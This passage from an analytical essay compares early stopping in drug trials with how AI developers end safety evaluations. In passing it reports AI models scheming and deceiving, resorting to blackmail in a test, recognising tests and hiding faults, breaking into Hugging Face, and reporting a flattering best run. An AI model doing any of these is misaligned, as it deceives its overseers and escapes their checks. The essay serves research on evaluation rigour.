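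In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori pointed to a second comparison that avoids most of the sorting problem. They compared the truncated trials with all trials on the same question, including the truncated ones, and the ratio was 0.85. If all the trials together showed a 20% reduction in risk, the truncated ones would show about 32%. They also argued that real research differs from their critics' simulations, because journals are more likely to publish successes and an early success may have a "freezing effect" that discourages further trials. Murad, Guyatt and colleagues (2017), in *Randomized trials addressing a similar question are commonly published*, later found that further trials often still appear after an early stop, so any freeze is incomplete.

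The objection rules out 0.71 as a measure of bias, because some of that gap would appear even if every trial had followed a perfect stopping rule. But a reader who has only one truncated trial should still expect the true effect to be smaller than the reported one, especially if the trial recorded few events. Goodman's group would agree whenever the effect looks implausibly large. A valid stopping rule controls the error rate of the verdict, but does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the effect's size. In the safety test, the developers that stop after 380 clean answers are right that the harm rate is below 1%, but would be wrong to report it as zero.

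Later work has not settled how large the overestimate usually is. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials and compared the apparent benefit of those that stopped early with the true benefit built into the simulation. This avoids the need for a fair comparison group, but the result depends on the assumptions made about how many drugs work and how well. Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, continued to argue that the overestimate can be large when events are few. Scott Berry has since renewed his criticism in a podcast from Berry Consultants, a company he partly owns, which designs trials with adaptive rules.

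### CLASS: six months of a longer study

The best-known dispute over a drug trial's cut-off date concerns CLASS, a trial of celecoxib, sold as Celebrex. Celecoxib is a COX-2 inhibitor, a type of painkiller that drug companies hoped would cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs such as ibuprofen. About 8,000 patients with arthritis took celecoxib, ibuprofen or diclofenac, another older drug. Silverstein, Faich and colleagues reported the trial in *Gastrointestinal Toxicity With Celecoxib vs Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs*, published in *JAMA* in September 2000. The paper concluded that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers, but it covered only six months of treatment, and the patients had continued for longer.

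Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, compared the CLASS paper with the FDA's documents. CLASS was really two trials, one planned to last up to 15 months and the other up to 12. The protocols named ulcer complications such as bleeding and perforation as the main outcome, but the paper gave equal prominence to a broader outcome that also counted ulcers with symptoms but no complications. Almost all the ulcer complications in the second half of the trials occurred in patients on celecoxib. The full-trial figures below come from the Therapeutics Initiative (2002), a drug evidence review group at the University of British Columbia that worked from the FDA's data.

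| Outcome | Celecoxib | Older drugs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer complications, six months | 11 patients | 20 patients | *p* = 0.09 |
| Complications and symptomatic ulcers, six months | 30 patients | 49 patients | *p* = 0.02 |
| Ulcer complications, full trials | 0.50% | 0.60% | relative risk 0.83 (0.46 to 1.5) |
| All serious adverse events, full trials | 6.8% | 5.8% | relative risk 1.17 (0.99 to 1.39) |

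The full-trial percentages for complications correspond to about 20 patients on celecoxib and 24 on the older drugs, so the difference had nearly disappeared. Even at six months, it had not been statistically significant for the outcome named in the protocols.

The longer results had already been disclosed when the paper appeared. BioCentury's *Celebrex celecoxib* noted in April 2000 that the companies had reported data from a 13-month study. According to The Pink Sheet's *Pharmacia/Pfizer Celebrex*, they submitted those data to the FDA on 13 June. In the submission, the companies acknowledged that there was no significant difference in serious complications, but they reported one for complications and symptomatic ulcers combined. The combined result is hard to interpret because fewer patients on celecoxib had an endoscopy, the examination that detects ulcers (3.4% versus 4.9%, according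 to the Therapeutics Initiative).

The investigators defended the six-month limit by arguing that people with stomach trouble had dropped out of the groups on older drugs in greater numbers, leaving behind patients at unusually low risk of ulcers. This can happen in long trials, and it would make the older drugs look safer than they were. But Jüni and colleagues found that withdrawals had risen gradually, with no jump after six months, and that the rates in the different groups had stayed roughly constant relative to one another. Pfizer, which marketed the drug with Pharmacia, has denied any intent to deceive.

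Perry (2001), in *Selective reporting of pharmaceutical data*, describes how the omission came out. *JAMA* had printed a cautiously favourable editorial with the trial. Michael Wolfe, a gastroenterologist who co-wrote the editorial, also sat on an FDA advisory committee, where he saw the complete results in February 2001. He said he was "flabbergasted". After the *Washington Post* reported the story that August, *JAMA*'s editor, Catherine DeAngelis, said that nobody had told the journal about the longer-term data. That year, the editors of 11 medical journals announced that they could ask to see the protocols and contracts of industry-funded studies, and might refuse papers whose authors lacked scientific independence.

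These measures came after the six-month results had spread. Jüni and colleagues report that buyers had ordered about 30,000 reprints of the article, and that annual sales of celecoxib rose from $2.6 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2001. Most of the 58 doctors at a workshop in Berne in December 2001 had not realised that the published trial was seriously biased.

CLASS had a safety monitoring board, but it did not prevent any of this. Its four members also co-wrote the paper, whereas the FDA now advises that board members have no other role in a trial. Even an independent board would have had limited influence, because it advises on when to stop treating patients, not on which months of data to publish.

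### VIGOR: two cut-off dates

Merck's VIGOR trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, compared another COX-2 inhibitor, rofecoxib (Vioxx), with the older drug naproxen in about 8,000 patients. Rofecoxib clearly reduced stomach complications, but the published analysis included 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the naproxen group.

The investigators stopped counting cardiovascular events on 10 February 2000 but kept counting stomach events for about another month. In that month, three more patients on rofecoxib and none on naproxen had heart attacks, bringing the totals to 20 and 4. The FDA received the additional cases, and the Therapeutics Initiative gives the relative risk in the FDA's data as 4.9, compared with about 4.2 on the published count.

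Merck and the authors replied that they had chosen the cut-off before seeing the results and that the three heart attacks happened after it. The journal published an expression of concern in December 2005, after learning that at least two of the authors had known about the three cases months before publication. In 2006 its editors added that a trial should not stop counting harms to the heart before it stops counting benefits to the stomach. Fixing the date in advance protects against choosing it to suit the results, but not against a plan that gives the expected benefit more time to appear than the possible harm.

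The missing month mattered less than the explanation given for the heart attacks that were reported. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that the trial report attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin has prevented in trials. The Therapeutics Initiative also found that the trial report had not fully reported other kinds of serious adverse events. Rofecoxib reduced complicated ulcers from 0.92% of patients to 0.40%, but 9.3% of patients on it had a serious adverse event, compared with 7.8% on naproxen.

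Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004. In a lecture reported by UCSF (2006), Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, said that withholding and manipulating data had delayed wider awareness of the drug's dangers. He advised researchers, "don't make the data fit your story."

### Researchers and companies without a committee

Most research has nothing like a monitoring committee. A psychologist can usually check the results at any time and decide alone whether to recruit more participants. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, asked American psychologists about this and received 2,155 replies. They told some respondents that more truthful answers would increase a donation to a charity of their choice. In that group, 58% admitted having decided whether to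 collect more data after checking whether their results were significant, and about 22% admitted having stopped earlier than planned because they had found the result they were looking for.

Without the incentive, 56% admitted continuing after a disappointing result and 16% admitted stopping early after a welcome one. The incentive made a larger difference to the answers about stopping early, which suggests that psychologists found it more embarrassing. These figures count anyone who had ever done either, so they do not show how many studies were affected. Only about a third of the psychologists the survey reached replied, and they may differ from the rest. Still, the answers suggest that continuing was more than twice as common as stopping early. Small samples may explain part of this, because a psychologist who plans for 20 participants has little to gain from stopping at 15.

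Commercial experiments record what people did, so researchers don't have to rely on self-reports. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and compares the results. In *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Ron Berman and colleagues (2018) studied 2,101 such tests on a platform where experimenters could follow the results every day. They looked for a sudden rise in the chance of stopping as a result crossed a given confidence level, since nothing else about a test should change abruptly at that point. They estimated that more than half of experimenters stopped when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among the tests affected, this raised the share of apparent successes that were false from about a third to about 40%.

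That increase is modest because most of the false successes would have occurred even in properly run tests. Most of the changes that companies tried had no real effect, and the tests required only 90% confidence, a weak standard of evidence that stopping rules cannot correct for.

### What carries over to AI testing

A safety evaluation often resembles an A/B test more than a drug trial. Results can arrive within minutes, and the team watching them may also decide when to stop. The findings on estimates apply directly. A developer that passes its model after 380 clean answers has recorded no events, so it can put an upper limit on the harm rate but can say little about how far below it the rate lies. Collecting more events is easier than in medicine. At a true rate of 0.5%, seeing 200 harmful answers would take about 40,000 requests, which is practical if software scores the answers but not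 if experts must read each one.

CLASS and VIGOR also show that counting the tests is not enough. A developer might run conversations of 50 turns but report the harm rate for only the first ten, or record successful tasks for a month longer than harmful ones. Either evaluation could run to its full planned length and still give false reassurance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers who stop a trial early explain why, who made the decision and what part the funder played. AI developers could report the same information with very little extra work, along with the cut-off date for each kind of result.

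Outsiders uncovered the problems with CLASS because they could compare the published paper with the protocols and complete data held by the FDA. Readers of an AI evaluation can make the same check only if the developer has given someone its plan and full results. A committee would also help by keeping interim results from the people who want to launch. This would be harder than in a drug trial, because an AI developer's own computers produce the results, whereas a drug company depends on hospitals to collect the data.

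A drug also stays the same throughout a trial, but a model can be retrained during its evaluation. A committee for AI would have to be told about every retraining, because the count has to start again for each new version.

The strongest medical argument for stopping early, made by Ellenberg and her colleagues, is that some patients would otherwise receive the worse treatment while the trial continued. This argument is weaker for AI, because a safety evaluation made up of written requests has no such patients. Delay can still deprive people of a useful model, but the developer can get a more precise answer without harming anyone in the test. Researchers are also more likely to correct mistakes in medicine, because they can run new trials of the same drug for decades. A developer may have replaced a model before anyone repeats its safety evaluation.

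## How AI developers have ended safety testing

AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a safety evaluation ends. Outsiders learn about these decisions from journalists' sources, independent testers, and system cards, in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025), who said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate its models. Windows Central reported in *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* that testers had up to six months with GPT-4,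 released in 2023, and that one person with knowledge of the work said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

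Automation could compensate for shorter testing, but it would have to speed up the work a great deal. Suppose testers are equally likely to discover a model's dangerous capability on any given day, and take two months on average. They would find it 95% of the time in six months, but only 8% of the time in five days. If automation made them ten times as fast, they would find it in five days 57% of the time. Matching the six-month search in five days would require a 36-fold speed-up. Automated tests also mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of, and it is unclear whether they would have found what testers took two months to find in GPT-4.

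The newspaper's sources also said that OpenAI had left out a test it had committed to running, which gives models extra training on specialised data to see whether someone could adapt them for misuse, such as making biological weapons. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had run this test only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, gave a result of this kind only for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that no standard required such tests and that it documented its methods openly.

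Complaints about haste go back at least to GPT-4o. In an article carried by the Sun Journal, three people said that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured in spring 2024 to rush through a new set of tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

By July 2026 the problem had spread beyond one company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers said they had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Developers often gave several groups a single shared connection with a cap on its use, so none could run a large evaluation in the time available. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, attributed this to access being voluntary, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers. An evaluator that insists on another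 month of testing may not be given access next time.

### What a deadline does to the evidence

A deadline ends testing whatever the results are. If OpenAI's leaders chose GPT-4o's launch date before testing began, good results could not have influenced the choice, so this was not motivated stopping in itself. A fixed deadline also doesn't raise the error rate the way repeated looks at the data do, but it does limit how much testers can find. In the example above, a reader who starts with a probability of 60% that the model has no dangerous capability should move to 97% after six months without a discovery, but only to 62% after five days. A developer that passes the model whenever testers find nothing will give false reassurance far more often with the shorter test.

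A developer that wants good results may still set an early deadline because it fears what a longer test would find. It may also keep to the date after good results but postpone it after bad ones, which makes the deadline a form of optional stopping. To detect this, outsiders would need to know how launch dates moved in response to results over many releases, and the press reports don't include that information. They show that some staff felt hurried, which is a reason to worry that the tests were weak but little evidence of why the testing stopped.

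The testing of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how an evaluator can handle a short deadline honestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model for three working days. The institute found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research, but warned that its tests could miss a model that did this very rarely or waited until it was sure it would not be caught. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week to test whether the model could help with biological weapons.

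Apollo Research, a private evaluator, received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. Its preliminary tests found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought that learning much would require substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It agreed with Anthropic to state that its work was not evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A less careful evaluator could have reported the same preliminary tests as a favourable result.

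Anthropic still released the model, relying on its other tests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review, argues that outside testers need more than a few days, although its author would probably have accepted the release after proper testing.

A testing deadline tied to public release can also come too late. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable misaligned model could do harm before anyone considers releasing it. Anthropic had taken a step in this direction with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it announced in April 2026. It held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. This was the first time Anthropic had delayed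 that decision for such a review, though 24 hours is very short.

### The argument over Claude Opus 4

The most detailed public argument about how a developer decides to stop testing concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes a wide range of safety tests the company ran before release. The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist doubted that these tests would have prevented the release of a misaligned model.

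Anthropic tested many snapshots of a model, saved during training, and used the results to guide further training. In nostalgebraist's view, this implied an unwritten stopping rule, which was to keep adjusting the model until it passed enough of the tests and then release it. Any model released under such a rule will have passed, but it may have done so because it is safe, because it learned to behave well only in the cases the tests cover, or because it recognises tests and hides what it would otherwise do.

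Apollo examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Apollo did not test the released version. Anthropic said it believed the released version would have done better, but nostalgebraist pointed out that a company that had adjusted its model until it looked aligned would naturally believe this.

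Two Anthropic employees who had worked on the assessment replied. One said it had relied mainly on people and software searching for inputs that made the model misbehave, and much less on fixed sets of tests. Anthropic had made little or no attempt to fix some of the problems this search found before publishing them. For example, when the model sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, Anthropic took only general measures to improve its behaviour, because staff did not understand the cause and thought that training it on similar scenarios would be too narrow a fix. The employee accepted that the company does train models to pass its tests on routine matters, such as refusing harmful requests. Searching until testers can find no more problems would also raise much the same concern as training against a fixed test, but Anthropic had not pushed this very far with Claude Opus 4.

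The same employee stressed that the alignment assessment was not meant to prove that the model was safe to release. The argument for its safety would rest mainly on evidence that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

The second employee said the rule was to keep testing until staff were reasonably confident that no remaining problem was severe enough to justify delaying the launch. They had tried to give less weight to tests they had used heavily in training, but had not deliberately kept any test unused until the end.

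This rule resembles the earlier release decision, in which the developer stops testing when another test would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent. But nobody had quantified the costs, so an outsider cannot calculate how often the rule would let a misaligned model through. The people applying it also worked for the company that would lose money from a delay. The employees' replies weaken the charge that Anthropic trained the model until it passed, because a company doing that would have had less bad news to publish about the version it released. But they don't show that the assessment would have caught a model that was good at hiding its behaviour, and one employee agreed that it might not catch more capable models of that kind.

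### Choosing a version is different from testing one for longer

If a developer keeps testing the same model, every harmful answer stays in the count. The count has to restart for a new version, but the old version's failures are still evidence about how the developer makes its models.

Suppose a developer's training method is equally likely to be good or poor. A good method produces safe versions 90% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time. Safe versions always pass the test, and unsafe ones pass 20% of the time by luck. The developer produces new versions until one passes, without improving the method.

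| Versions that failed before one passed | Probability that the passing version is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 4 | 36% |

The passing version has the same test record in every row, so a reader who sees only that record will assume a probability of 83% each time. But each earlier failure makes it more likely that the method is poor and that the pass was luck. In practice, developers try to fix the faults they find, so the probability may fall less or even rise. Readers still need to know how many versions failed and what changed after each failure.

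More testing helps when a faulty version may have passed by luck. After four failures, passing a second test with fresh requests would raise the probability that the new version is safe from 36% to 74%. But if retraining has taught the model to hide a fault in tests, thousands more requests of the same kind will not reveal it. For example, if retraining cures a fault one time in ten, teaches the model to hide it one time in ten, and otherwise changes nothing, half of the versions that pass will still have the fault.

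One remedy nostalgebraist proposed was to keep some tests out of the training process and run them only on the final version. If such a test caught 80% of the models that were hiding the fault, a pass would raise the probability of a real cure from 50% to 83%. As nostalgebraist acknowledged, it is hard to know what to do if the final version fails. The developer will presumably try to fix the fault and test again, and the reserved test would then influence training too. A developer could slow this down by keeping several reserved tests and using them rarely.

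One of the Anthropic employees argued that a deceptive model would probably have made a mistake at some point in its development, and that the team had looked at many earlier snapshots of the model without seeing signs of this. The argument is reasonable for a model that learns to deceive gradually, but weaker for one that becomes good at deception before it has much reason to deceive.

Outside testers often see only an unfinished version of a model. A former OpenAI employee criticised this practice in the *Financial Times* report, and OpenAI answered that the versions it tested were nearly identical to the final ones. With Claude Opus 4.6, the UK institute later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the released model. This confirmation addresses the criticism better than OpenAI's assurance does, though it is less informative than repeating all the tests.

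For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic made the opposite choice and counted the highest score that any snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. This reduces false reassurance but produces more false alarms, because each extra snapshot is another chance to score too high by luck.

### Stopping before the answer is known

A developer can also end an evaluation by assuming that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on catastrophic risks, required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. In May 2025 the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It applied the stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, and released the model. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's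 chief science officer, said Anthropic's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use such help to try to make a virus like the one that causes COVID-19.

Stopping testing and adding safeguards can be the right decision even when more tests are available. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, releasing a dangerous one without extra safeguards costs 100 units, and the safeguards cost 3 and prevent the harm. Another test costs 1 and catches half of dangerous models. A clean result would lower the probability of danger only to 18%, so the developer would still want the safeguards. It would take four clean results in a row to make them unnecessary, and four tests would cost more than the safeguards, so the developer should add the safeguards without testing further.

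If Anthropic was wrong about Claude Opus 4, it was probably too cautious, in which case it spent money on unnecessary security and blocked some harmless requests. Stopping a test early as a precaution therefore needs less evidence than stopping on favourable results, but only if the safeguards work. Anthropic also reached a favourable conclusion when it ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. The company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy contained no public definition, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out. Outsiders could see that the model had the ASL-3 safeguards, but they had no published standard for checking whether it needed more.

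Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave a small number of partners access for cyber defence and did not offer the model to the public, although its own policy did not require this. The company gave up sales because of an unwelcome result, which counts against the idea that commercial pressure always decides when testing stops.

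### When the tests stop being informative

Anthropic's policy had another threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The company had planned to rule this out for Claude Opus 4.6 with automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do the job. The model passed most of them. One task was to make computer code run faster, and Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model achieved a 427-fold improvement with an experimental set of supporting tools.

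Anthropic concluded that most of these tests no longer provided useful evidence, said it would probably discontinue them, and relied mainly on a staff survey to judge that the model had not crossed the threshold. It is reasonable to treat such tests as one-sided, because a researcher's job includes much more than short, well-defined tasks, and a model could pass all of them and still be unable to do the job. But if a developer accepts a low score as reassurance and turns to other evidence after a high one, a dangerous model has more than one chance of being judged safe, much as it does when a failed run is discarded. High scores should at least make the developer less confident. Anthropic acknowledged this, calling its case weaker than for any previous model.

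In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 members of staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do so. Anthropic then contacted all five who gave unwelcome answers. It reported that each had either judged the model against a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about its abilities on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

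The company contacted the five because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. But people can misread a question in either direction. Suppose one in five respondents on each side had misread it. Checking only the five unwelcome answers would remove one and leave four. Checking all 16 would also find about two people who had said "unlikely" by mistake, bringing the total to six.

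METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had selectively followed up with employees whose answers to the survey implied higher risk. METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe this pressure had been strong, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, so METR considered Anthropic's phrase "none of the participants" inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

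METR was more concerned about the survey itself. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced a perfectly reassuring result. The survey's introduction told staff that their answers would be a main input to the decision on safeguards, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR concluded that Anthropic's published evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. The decision to stop was probably still correct, because METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of such automation in the months since release.

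Anthropic also took precautions in case its judgement was wrong. It released Claude Opus 4.6 with the security measures the model would have needed if it had crossed the threshold, and prepared the sabotage risk report its policy would then have required. The company compared this approach with its ASL-3 decision from the previous year.

In the next survey, for Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its supporting tools. Anthropic suspected that further conversations would have lowered these numbers, as before, but it published the original answers without holding any. This is an improvement, because readers can decide for themselves how much to discount the raw figures. However, the main evidence was now even less formal. By then Anthropic had a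 new threshold, which included doubling the pace of AI progress. After talking to employees and observing their work, its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model had not reached this threshold.

The company also found mistakes late in the evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. One fault had limited how much text some models could work with during the tests. Anthropic fixed it and reran the affected tests on Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had already released that model and higher scores would have been unwelcome. It also checked test records for cheating, which can make a score too high, and for broken tools and refusals, which can make it too low. Unlike the follow-up to the survey, these checks could correct errors in either direction. A team that is still finding mistakes near the end of an evaluation has probably not found them all, so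 it has reason to keep looking.

AI models, like human staff, can prolong a search for a better result. When a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to make some code run faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished improving the code, mostly repeats of the same code. It recorded an unusually fast run as a new best, although its notes listed a slower time as the stable median. This was ordinary work, not a safety evaluation, but Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively under time pressure to debug that model's own tests and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that hurried teams might accept changes they did not fully understand. If developers let a model choose which runs to report, they will need to check its stopping rule as well as their own.

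A case from September 2026 is harder to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether the model could run a manipulative influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between capable models and because its targets were simulated people. Both objections are sensible, but the second would apply equally to a low score, so it matters whether Anthropic would have called that inconclusive too. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests, so it did not dismiss all unfavourable evidence.

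### What outsiders still cannot see

These are a handful of cases, and most of the detailed ones come from Anthropic. They cannot show how often AI developers stop testing for good or bad reasons, or whether Anthropic does better or worse than its competitors. Disclosure also affects which developers are criticised. If Anthropic had published only "none out of 16", outsiders would have had no reason to ask about the five conversations.

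Even detailed disclosure left gaps. METR learned only through private correspondence that one of the five had never answered the question directly. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review, although it removed nothing. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would at least have known if the review had been blocked. The press accounts of OpenAI rely largely on anonymous sources, and people who think testing went well have less reason to contact a journalist.

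None of this shows what the people who ended the tests wanted, or how much their wishes influenced them. The best evidence would be how a developer treats welcome and unwelcome results across many releases, including launches it postponed and reassuring results it rechecked. Developers hold most of the relevant records, and outsiders will see them only if developers volunteer them or rules on testing periods and audits require disclosure.

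## Rules on how long safety testing must last

A written rule could stop a developer from ending its tests as soon as the results look good, but most current rules let the developer decide when to stop. Those that set a minimum time include few requirements for what has to happen during it.

### Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, sets no minimum length for testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company. The board and the trust have to approve an assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other AI systems already pose.

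The policy doesn't fix the tests beforehand either. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This is partly reasonable, since a fixed list of tests can go out of date, as the automated research tasks did for Claude Opus 4.6. But a team that sees the results before deciding how much evidence is enough can ask for more when the results are bad and less when they are good. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is milder. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but it notes that Anthropic's new public risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

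Fixed schedules can cause problems too. Anthropic's first policy required a round of evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late, using the extra time to get better performance from its models, and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

Outside review rarely comes in time to affect a decision. It is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a risk report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Even then, the reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust, and they have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by that point. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the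 trust consider the report.

A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could catch a missing report, but probably not a test that ended early, because the policy has no rule on when testing may end.

How long Anthropic will delay a model also depends on its competitors. If it is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it promises to delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes no such promise when rivals are close, because if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. That may be a good reason to release a riskier model, but a rival's progress isn't evidence that the model is safe, so a release under those conditions doesn't show that the tests went well.

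### Thresholds that a weak test can miss

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group approves the threat descriptions behind these thresholds. Google DeepMind defines its "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way.

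Under rules like these, the extra safeguards apply only if someone finds that the model has crossed a threshold. The developer in effect assumes that the model is not dangerous, so a short or careless test makes a favourable result more likely. The main protection is a commitment to "elicitation", which means trying hard to bring out everything the model can do. METR found this commitment in only seven of the twelve policies, and commitments on when or how often to evaluate in nine. xAI's policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

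California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Its clause on thresholds requires them to describe how they define and assess thresholds, but lets them choose the tests.

### When a quick screen can end testing

Full tests of a dangerous ability can take experts months, so companies often use a quicker assessment to decide which models need them. Microsoft's framework, for example, has a lighter first stage, followed by a "deeper capability assessment" that places a model at one of four risk levels. Similarly, between its regular reports, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis of a new public model only if it first determines that the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

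A reassuring screen is a sound reason to stop if the screen rarely misses a dangerous model. Let *s* be the fraction of dangerous models that the screen flags, and *f* the fraction of those that the full test then catches. The two stages together miss a fraction

1 − *s* × *f*

of dangerous models. If the full test catches 90%, running it on every model would miss 10%. With a screen that flags 99% of dangerous models, the combined figure is 10.9%, which is a small price. With a screen that flags 70%, it is 37%. Improving the full test can't bring the figure below 1 − *s*, because the models that the screen misses never reach the full test.

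False alarms at the screening stage matter much less, since they only lead to more testing. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, the screen costs 1 unit and the full test costs 20. If the screen flags 99% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, the average cost per model is

1 + 20 × (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 5.8,

compared with 20 for testing every model fully. A developer should therefore set the screen to go off easily.

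*s* is hard to know. To show with 95% confidence that a screen catches at least 99% of dangerous models, a developer would have to try it on 299 models known to be dangerous and catch all of them. Nobody has that many such models, so developers have to rely on reasoning about the tasks instead. Anthropic, for instance, used "yellow-line" tests that were easier to run than the "red-line" tests for stronger safeguards. It designed them so that a model that could not do the yellow-line tasks could not do the red-line ones either.

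That reasoning holds only if the testers see the model's best work. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A model that solves a task one time in five will probably fail a single attempt, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

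The yellow-line rule also treated good and bad results differently. Testing could end after a low score, but after a high one Anthropic had to either pause training and deployment until it had stronger safeguards in place or design and run new tests. Further testing is the right response to a high score on the screening test. But if the developer can keep designing tests until one gives a low score, a dangerous model gets repeated chances to pass, much as it does when a developer discards failed runs. Naming the follow-up test before running the screening test would prevent this.

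When developers screen a new model by comparing it with earlier ones, the choice of earlier model matters. Suppose each new model gains four points on a scale of ability, and a gain of ten points triggers full testing. A developer that compares each model with its immediate predecessor will never run the full tests, whereas one that compares it with the last fully tested model will run them on the third new model. Anthropic's clause uses models whose risks the company has already analysed as the reference, so small gains add up. However, the clause for public models compares only capability, and a new model may be no more capable than the old one but more inclined to deceive.

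### The European Union's 20 business days

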